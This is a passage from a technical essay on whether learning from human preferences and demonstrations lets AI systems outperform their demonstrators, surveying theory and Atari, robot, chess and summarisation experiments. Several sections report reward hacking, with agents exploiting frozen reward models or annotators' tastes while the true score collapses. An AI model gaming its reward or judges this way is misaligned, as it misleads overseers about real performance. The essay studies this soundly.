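The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum, and the right side is the learned policy's maximum shortfall. Because the weights add up to at most 1, a mismatch in features accounts for at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ of this maximum. At each step, the estimated reward may be too high for the learned policy and too low for the optimal one, a difference of up to $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty$. With discounting, a loss of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

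Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, the reward error is 0.01 and the feature-matching error is 0.1. The required shortfall is

$$0.1 + \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05} = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$$

If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, the highest possible total is 20, so the demonstrator's shortfall has to exceed 2.5 per cent of that. The same argument works for the best single demonstration if its value replaces $J(\mathcal{D})$. This test is harder to pass because the best demonstration has a smaller shortfall than the average one.

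The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, a demonstrator with a shortfall of 0.3 fails the test, but the learner may still surpass the demonstrator, because the bound allows for errors that are as large as possible and always favour the wrong policy. An estimate that is 0.01 too high in every state does no harm, because it raises the value of every policy equally, but the formula still adds 0.4 for it. The theorem is also hard to use for prediction, because computing $\epsilon_\Phi$ requires the optimal policy, which the developer does not have.

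When a reward model gives one score to a whole answer, there is only one step and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. A reward model that was accurate to within 0.01 on every possible answer would then add only 0.02 to the required shortfall. However, the possible answers include strange text that no annotator has seen, where the error may be very large. The KL penalty keeps the policy away from most such text, but it also prevents the policy from reaching the optimum.

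### What rankings add to demonstrations

Demonstrations alone give little information about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Brown, Goo and Niekum cite earlier proofs that nobody can recover the correct reward from observed behaviour without further information, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal.

They illustrate the problem with a single choice among three actions. The demonstrator takes the best one. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two explains this choice perfectly, even if one of the others is tolerable and the other disastrous. A learner with this reward acts correctly while the best action is available. If it becomes unavailable, the remaining two have equal reward, so the learner has no reason to avoid the disastrous one. Ranking all three actions fixes this because it also orders the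 two that the demonstrator did not take.

When the demonstrator is imperfect, IRL has a further problem, because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes seem right. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who are still learning the task and approach good behaviour only over time. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring what such a person wants, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

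Brown, Goo and Niekum measure what remains unknown by the volume of weight vectors $w$ that fit the data. Let $\Phi_\pi$ be the discounted feature totals of policy $\pi$. Learning that policy 1 is at least as good as policy 2 restricts the weights to

$$w^T(\Phi_{\pi_1} - \Phi_{\pi_2}) \ge 0$$

which cuts the space of weights with a flat plane and keeps one side. An optimal demonstration gives one such constraint for each alternative policy. A full ranking gives all of these and also constraints among the alternatives. It can therefore never leave more ambiguity than the demonstration, and it may leave much less.

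They also estimate how fast the ambiguity shrinks. If comparisons are random and always correct, each one removes about half of the remaining wrong hypotheses. Removing $x$ per cent of them then takes

$$k = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

comparisons. For 99 per cent this gives 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough.

A large model needs far more than seven comparisons. With 4,096 weights, just halving the uncertainty about each weight shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^{4096}$, which takes 4,096 comparisons by the same formula. People also make mistakes, and a comparison that is correct 70 per cent of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information instead of 1, which raises the requirement to roughly 35,000. This is still feasible, since InstructGPT's rankings produced at least 200,000 pairs. The estimate is rough because pairs from one ranking overlap and training adjusts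 the whole network rather than only its last layer.

Brown, Goo and Niekum produced rankings without human feedback by adding random actions to a cloned policy, assuming that more randomness makes the policy worse. A learner can therefore extrapolate beyond its demonstrator without such feedback if it has some other reliable way to order behaviour from worse to better.

### How RLHF makes rare good answers common

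The exact optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty, from which DPO starts, allows a direct comparison with the demonstrations. To derive it for a single prompt, one looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves this by introducing a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

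$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging and taking exponentials gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}\; e^{-(\lambda+\beta)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every answer and only rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so we can write it as $1/Z$. The optimum is therefore proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. It is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave.

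Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Reward | Reference probability | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 7.4 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 0.52 |

The products add up to 5.28, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The mean reward rises from 0.35 to 1.38. A weaker penalty allows a larger gain, with a mean of 1.91 at $\beta = 0.25$ compared with 0.81 at $\beta = 1$.

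If the reference model is a perfect copy of the demonstrators, RLHF has no exposure bias to correct, yet the mean still rises from 0.35 to 1.38. So in theory RLHF can beat the average demonstration by a wide margin without correcting any distribution shift. The trained policy writes nothing new, but it produces the best answer about half the time, while the demonstrators produce it once in twenty attempts.

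Fan also proves that weighted SFT, which trains by imitation on answers sampled from the reference model and weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, has the same target distribution. In the example, each copy of the best answer would count about 55 times as much as a copy of the worst. Because the reference model there copies the demonstrators perfectly, weighting the demonstrations themselves would work equally well. Beating the average demonstrator thus requires information about which answers are good, but in principle it doesn't require reinforcement learning or the model's own text.

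### When a model can beat the best demonstration

In the three-answer example, the mean reward can approach 2 but never exceed it, because 2 is the reward of the best answer available. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves the general rule that RLHF cannot produce an answer the reference model would never write, because the KL penalty would then be infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers the extreme case in which the reference model never succeeds on a prompt. The optimum is then the reference model itself, so training changes nothing.

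Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the rule seldom excludes an answer completely. Under the rule, the reference model may also give some probability to answers better than any in its training data.

Suppose 100 people answer the same prompt. Each answer has five parts, and each part has an independent 30 per cent chance of being good. The average answer has 1.5 good parts. All five parts are good in only 0.24 per cent of answers, so there is a 78 per cent chance that none of the 100 people writes one. The best demonstration will probably have four good parts.

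Suppose a model learns to write each part exactly as these people do, and the reward is one point per good part. With $\beta = 0.25$, training multiplies the odds that a given part is good by $e^4$, or about 55. Each part is then good 96 per cent of the time, so the average answer has 4.8 good parts and 81 per cent of answers have all five. The policy's average answer now has more good parts than the best demonstration, although each part is something that people write.

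Real answers may be harder to combine, since a good opening from one writer may not fit a good conclusion from another. The reward model must also score complete answers correctly when it has seen almost none. Abreu and colleagues call a related process skill generalisation. They consider questions that require two facts when no single expert knows both, so a model can answer only by combining what it learned from different experts.

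Even if a better answer is possible, training has to find it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's coverage by the number of samples it needs on average to produce an optimal answer, so lower is better. This number is 20 in the three-answer example and about 410 in the five-part one. Best-of-n always samples from the reference model, so coverage directly limits its performance. In the three-answer example, 16 samples include the best answer 56 per cent of the time.

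Reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes during training, and the policy's coverage can get worse. In the three-answer example, a basic policy-gradient update changes each answer's log-score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the mean reward. At the start, this product is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.35) = 0.16$ for the middling answer and $0.05 \times (2 - 0.35) = 0.08$ for the best one. The middling answer becomes more likely relative to the best one only because the policy samples it more often.

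Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this effect is extreme. The reference model needs at most six samples on average to find an optimal answer, but training makes that answer exponentially rare while the mean reward keeps rising. Training then needs an exponential number of steps to recover. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much. The example is artificial, but it assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the failure.

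Their remedy is to periodically make the current policy the new reference and continue training with a strong penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, this would have no advantage over using a weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with penalty $\beta/k$, so two rounds at 0.5 would give the mean of 1.91 found above for 0.25. In that paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference led to a significantly higher true reward than lowering $\beta$, possibly because real training does not reach the exact optimum.

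### Averaging out the judges' mistakes

The calculations so far assumed a correct reward. In RLHF the reward comes from annotators, who make mistakes, but a model can still learn better judgement than theirs if those mistakes are independent.

Suppose five judges each pick the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time. A majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84$$

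A majority vote of twenty-five such judges would be right about 98 per cent of the time. This is an instance of a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which holds that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

A reward model can achieve something similar with one judgement per pair, because it combines judgements on many similar pairs. If annotators prefer the better kind of answer 70 per cent of the time, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The reward model then always ranks the better kind higher, even though each annotator is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

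Suppose every annotator is right about 70 per cent of pairs, but they are all wrong about the same 30 per cent. The reward model then learns the wrong order for those pairs, and adding annotators does not help. Some of the models that Liu and colleagues review exclude this by assumption. These models give each annotator a reliability $b$ and set the probability of choosing answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ to $\sigma(b\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)])$. For any positive $b$, the better answer is chosen more than half the time, so mistakes always average out.

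Voters can share mistakes without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes such as the same misleading evidence, the same concepts or the same noisy room. Annotators who follow the same written instructions share one such cause. The entry also describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. Votes are plausibly independent only if we hold all their common causes fixed, but some combinations of causes are misleading and make most voters likely to be wrong.

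For example, suppose judges are right 80 per cent of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth, which are deceptive. Their overall accuracy is again 70 per cent, but a majority of five is now right only 79 per cent of the time. Adding more judges barely helps, and accuracy settles at 80 per cent for very large groups because the majority then gets nearly all the deceptive questions wrong.

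Low-temperature sampling averages out demonstrators' mistakes in the same way, but without judges. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can beat even a single demonstrator who answers randomly a fixed share of the time. In their chess experiments, most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small share of positions, which is consistent with it removing occasional blunders. They add that this kind of averaging is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

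When there are many possible wrong answers, a model can learn to answer well even from sources that are usually wrong. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts from simulated experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of them. With 100 experts whose errors were independent, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

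They also describe a way to surpass every demonstrator without lowering the temperature. The proof that a plain imitator cannot beat its best expert assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any given question. In reality, lawyers write more about law than other people do. Suppose two experts each know one of two fields perfectly and are always wrong in the other, so each is right half the time overall. If 80 per cent of the text in each field comes from the expert who knows it, a perfect imitator is right 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who attributes a model's advantage over individual demonstrators to RLHF has to account for this, since SFT alone may have produced it.

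### Is RLHF itself a kind of imitation?

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF implicitly imitates the answers that annotators chose. If so, the quality of those answers would still seem to limit the model, as it would for any imitator.

Their argument starts with a policy of the form $\pi_\phi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_\phi(y)}$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Training this policy to imitate the chosen answers $y_w$ means minimising

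$$-r_\phi(y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_\phi(y)}$$

The sum covers every possible answer, so nobody can compute it directly. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference distribution with just the two answers in the comparison, giving each a probability of one half. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w) - r_\phi(y_l)\big)$$

which is the loss that developers use to train reward models. The reinforcement learning stage then copies $\pi_\phi$ into the final model. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF therefore amounts to imitating the chosen answers.

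The replacement is a rough approximation, as the three-answer example shows. Suppose both answers in each pair come from the reference model, and annotators choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards. One can then calculate how often each answer appears among the chosen ones and compare this with the exact RLHF optimum:

| Distribution | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward |
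|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Chosen answers | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| RLHF with $\beta = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 |

Even at $\beta = 1$, RLHF goes well beyond the chosen answers. Each pair contains two samples and one winner, so an answer can be at most twice as common among the winners as among the samples. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ has no such limit. The reward model learns how strongly one answer tends to beat another, and the policy can extend that trend, producing high-reward answers more often than they appear among the winners.

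Imitating the chosen answers would still differ from imitating demonstrations, because the model usually writes those answers and people only choose among them. A perfect copy of the chosen answers would score 0.49 on average, compared with 0.35 for a perfect copy of the demonstrators. The developer could then collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and raise the average again. The proof that a perfect imitator scores the same as its source still applies, but the source is now a set of selected answers that improves with each round.

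The word "imitation" can cover RLHF in a still broader sense. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about which text to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. If $\pi^*$ is the optimum derived above, the RLHF objective equals

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Maximising the reward with a KL penalty is the same as matching the distribution $\pi^*$. But no person has demonstrated $\pi^*$, so matching it does not limit the model to the demonstrators' level.

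In Xiao and colleagues' analysis, SFT on the chosen answers has the same ideal target as RLHF, and they attribute its worse results to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to any answer in the data. A model that cannot fit the data exactly therefore spreads its probability widely and writes too many of the poorer answers. RLHF minimises the divergence in the other direction, which lets the model ignore part of the data and concentrate on answers with high rewards. If they are right, some of RLHF's advantage resembles the effect of a lower sampling temperature.

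## Games and simulated robots with a known score

In video games and robot simulations, software calculates a score, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. Researchers can train a model on only human judgements or demonstrations, without showing it the score, and then use the score to measure its performance. Exploiting annotators' tastes does not by itself raise this score. The same score applies to the demonstrators, so researchers can compare them with the model without relying on anyone's opinion.

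To hide the score, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the points display in every Atari game, since a network could otherwise have learned to read it. They also withheld the signals that a player had lost a life or that a game had ended, because these indicate that something went wrong.

### Comparisons without demonstrations

The agents in this 2017 work had no demonstrations and began by acting at random. Contractors read a short description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They took three to five seconds per pair, and could answer that the clips were equally good or say they couldn't tell which was better. A reward model learned from the answers while the policy trained on the reward model's scores, and the contractors kept receiving clips of the policy's latest behaviour. For comparison, the team trained some agents directly on the true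 score, and others on the answers of a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true score. This is surprising because the comparisons contain less information than the score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high score, so the policy got useful guidance earlier.

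Shaping also explains the result for Ant, a four-legged robot. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their comparisons worked much better than the simulated judge's. The task's own reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the paper's authors supplied the feedback for two of the eight tasks, so small differences mean little.

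The Atari results were more mixed. With the simulated judge, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true score in Beam Rider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. They eventually came close in Seaquest and Q\*bert, but never matched them in Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated ones. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

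The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that acts at random almost never succeeds, so the score gives it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the true score with a similar algorithm. Another algorithm, DQN, reached comparable results from the true score alone, so the advantage of human feedback depended on the learning algorithm. These wins over the true score don't show that the agents could beat a human player, since they were compared only with other programs.

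These experiments still count against the strongest form of the correction view. The agents learned only from the judgements and their own practice, without demonstrations, so there was no exposure bias from imitation to correct.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them, after 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The method was meant for behaviour like this, which is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and because these behaviours had no score, the evidence for them is video.

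Distribution shift did cause one failure, but it affected the reward model. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the policy later produced behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, this sometimes led to an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which resulted in very long rallies.

### Adding an expert's demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added a human demonstrator to the same kind of experiment. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The policy first learned to imitate the tester and then trained on a reward model, while a second loss term kept pulling it towards the tester's actions. In most runs, a simulated judge gave the comparisons used to train the reward model.

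The table shows average scores for agents trained on 6,800 simulated comparisons, plus extra pairs in which the tester's clip automatically won. The last column shows scores for a similar learner that received the true score.

| Game | Tester's average | Tester's best | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
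| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro. The agent's average score in Breakout is also slightly above the tester's best game, but scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

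The tester was weak in all three games and lost at Pong by eight points on average. This fits the theoretical condition that a demonstrator must fall far enough short of the optimum to be surpassed. The demonstrations contributed little to these wins. Agents that learned from comparisons alone did at least as well as those that had demonstrations, scoring 100 in Breakout, 1,600 in Enduro and 19 in Pong.

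In the other six games the agent stayed well below the tester, yet about 1,000 comparisons were enough for it to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. This pattern fits the correction view, but the last column suggests that the learning algorithm was also a limit. Even the agent with the true score fell short of the tester's average in five of the six games where the learned-reward agent did. The learned reward most clearly held the agent back in Hero, although the test is uneven because the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

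In some runs, human contractors replaced the simulated judge. Their feedback led to better results than the simulated judge's only in Beam Rider, and to clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

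Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the reward model's score while the true score collapsed, an early example of over-optimisation. When feedback continued during training, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared, and lasting exploitation occurred only with frozen models.

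### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues tested whether a learner can surpass its demonstrators with no feedback during policy training. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), takes 12 demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model to pairs of excerpts, treating the one from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, and then trains a policy on that reward. Most of the demonstrators were deliberately poor, partly trained game-playing programs.

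In the main experiments, the demonstrations were ranked by their true score, so the score was not completely hidden from the method. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the Atari tests with crowdworkers, who watched pairs of demonstrations and picked the better one. The results are the best of three training runs, so they overstate how well the method typically performs.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowdworkers' ranking | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
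|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when trained on the true ranking of the demonstrations, and in five when trained on the crowdworkers' ranking. The accuracy of the ranking was a poor predictor of success. In Beam Rider the crowdworkers were right 63 per cent of the time, yet the policy scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In Hero they were right 78 per cent of the time, but the policy scored almost nothing, as it did with the true ranking. Hero requires the player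 to find a way through a maze while pursuing several goals, and the learned reward did not extrapolate to better play.

A high score doesn't always mean that the reward model was good. In Q\*bert, the reward model made poor predictions for unfamiliar play, but the policy found a method that was in none of the demonstrations. It repeatedly earned points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

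Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It lost in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. In the simulated robot tasks, it beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality for Hopper and HalfCheetah. With the better set of Ant demonstrations, it covered a distance of 7, compared with 55 for the best demonstration.

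T-REX surpassed its demonstrators more often than Ibarz and colleagues' agents did, largely because T-REX's demonstrators were much worse. On Seaquest it scored 747, which beat the best demonstration it saw but was only about 1 per cent of the human tester's average.

### How much of the gain could be correction?

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* introduces D-REX, which needs no human rankings because it ranks runs of a cloned policy by how much random action they contain. The paper again uses partly trained programs as demonstrators and reports the best of three runs. It also gives the plain clone's score, so readers can estimate how much correcting drift could have contributed.

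| Task | Clone | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 944 | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | −116 | 188 | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,269 | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 29.8 | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 83.4 | 85.5 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | 8.6 | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 1,014 | 770 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 530 | 524 | 720 | 801 |
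| Space Invaders | 426 | 539 | 930 | 1,123 |

Perfect correction of distribution shift would raise the clone to the level of the average demonstration. In Breakout this would add 4.7 points, and the gain from clone to D-REX is 65 points, so correction could account for about 7 per cent of the gain. The same calculation gives 4 per cent in Beam Rider, 1 per cent in Enduro and 28 per cent in HalfCheetah, where the clone was especially bad. In Seaquest the clone already matched its demonstrator, so there was nothing to correct. Most of the improvement in these tasks must therefore come from something other than correction.

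D-REX used only its automatic ranking, not human preferences. In Pong, this ranking did not help, and D-REX did far worse than the behavior-cloned policy. In Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q\*bert, D-REX beat the best Atari demonstrations by 39 per cent on average.

D-REX outscored agents trained on a reward of one point per time step in every game except Pong. The team ran this test because random actions end a game early, so D-REX might have learned only to survive. However, generative adversarial imitation learning, which had no ranking, scored 2,700 on Hopper, higher than both D-REX and the best demonstration, so even a method designed to copy can sometimes outscore its demonstrations.

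### Chess without preferences

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, states that an imitating agent is generally not designed to outperform its expert. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues did outperform their experts, without a reward model or any judgements.

Each model had 50 million parameters and trained on games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. It learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. It received no board positions or rules, and its training did not reward winning, although the transcripts included the result of each game. Zhang and colleagues then rated the models by having them play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

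The model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature near zero. A second model, trained on games by players rated up to 1300, reached about the same level. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much the model gains when low-temperature sampling favours the players' more common moves over their scattered blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top-ranked move rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

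The model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. Stronger players may share the same gaps in understanding, which a majority vote would not correct. To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions. Moves varied most among players rated below 1000, less among those below 1300 and least among those below 1500. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

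Beating the demonstrators therefore does not by itself show that preferences were responsible, so an imitator sampled at low temperature is a necessary control. The clone in the D-REX experiments partly serves as this control. It beat the best demonstration only in Q\*bert, and according to the paper, a clone may slightly outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are roughly random. Averaging out mistakes cannot easily explain a Breakout policy that scored three times as much as the clone.

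### Recent work on imperfect and mixed demonstrations

In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) try to make this kind of extrapolation work in a harder task, capture the flag, where teams can gain an advantage and lose it again. They argue that short excerpts are misleading in long tasks, because one may show an attack and the other a defence. D-REX also pairs excerpts in a way that favours rewards that rise over time, so its reward cannot easily fall when a player loses ground. Their method compares whole games and discards pairs in which the noise-based ranking contradicts the actual score or result. The learned rewards followed the state of the game better than D-REX's did, and they tried the resulting policies on physical robot boats. But because the method uses the score to filter its data, the score is no longer an independent test.

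*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that learns from preferences together with good and bad demonstrations, which may also be ranked. On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, LEOPARD did better than the usual sequence of inverse reinforcement learning followed by preference training. The best mixture of feedback varied by task. Good demonstrations alone gave the highest scores on Ant and a lunar landing task, and adding preferences helped most on HalfCheetah.

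This work used simulated preferences and demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward, so its results cannot show whether a learner would surpass a weak human. LEOPARD also ranks good demonstrations above anything the agent does at any point in training. Once an agent overtakes its demonstrator, that ranking is wrong and could lower the agent's performance. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar effect in Breakout, where automatically preferring the tester's mediocre play lowered the agent's score.

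*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach. It assumes a stated limit on how far the demonstrator is from optimal and studies which rewards remain possible, rather than how to beat the demonstrator.

### What does not carry over to language

Essays, summaries and advice have no hidden score, so researchers usually test a language model trained on human preferences by asking people, or a model that imitates them, which answer they prefer. If the judges in training and testing share a weakness, a language model that exploits it will do well on the test. Ibarz and colleagues recognised the loopholes in Hero only because the game had its own score. Without one, the same failure in text could look like steady improvement.

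The size of the gains does not transfer to language models either. Most of these experiments used partly trained programs or novices as demonstrators, and scores in some games can grow almost without limit. Developers of language models select and instruct their demonstrators, which leaves a model less room to outperform them. Game agents can also practise for tens of millions of frames and discover tactics by trial and error, whereas a KL penalty normally keeps a language model close to the text it already tends to write.

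Short clips of game behavior are also easier to judge than long text. An annotator who watches a two-second clip of one car overtaking another is unlikely to misjudge it, while a long answer may contain an error that takes an hour to find. Brown and colleagues could calculate from the game scores how accurately crowdworkers ranked Atari demonstrations. For most text, researchers can measure only how often annotators agree, which doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

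Lowering the temperature also helps language models, at least on questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved their scores. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote may repeat.

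## People comparing model text with human text

Researchers compare language models with people by asking judges to choose between a model's text and a person's. A model that imitated people perfectly would win half of these choices, so a model that wins more than half has exceeded that level. The significance of this result depends on who wrote the human text, how hard they tried and what the judges could check.

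### Summaries of Reddit posts

Users of the discussion site Reddit often end a long post with a short summary, labelled "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) treated these users as demonstrators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, selecting 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and training GPT-3-style models to imitate the summaries. More than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships.

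Contractors then compared pairs of summaries and chose the one that would better convey the post to somebody who read nothing else. Before seeing the post, they read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would overlook. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. A reward model was trained on these comparisons, and the policies were trained on its scores across a million practice summaries.

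Annotators preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning 43 per cent of the time. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was 70 per cent, according to OpenAI's own account of the work.

Some of this advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote close to the 48-token limit and the Reddit users did not. To correct for it, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary wins from the policies that wrote the pair and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the result for summaries of equal length. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 per cent of the time.

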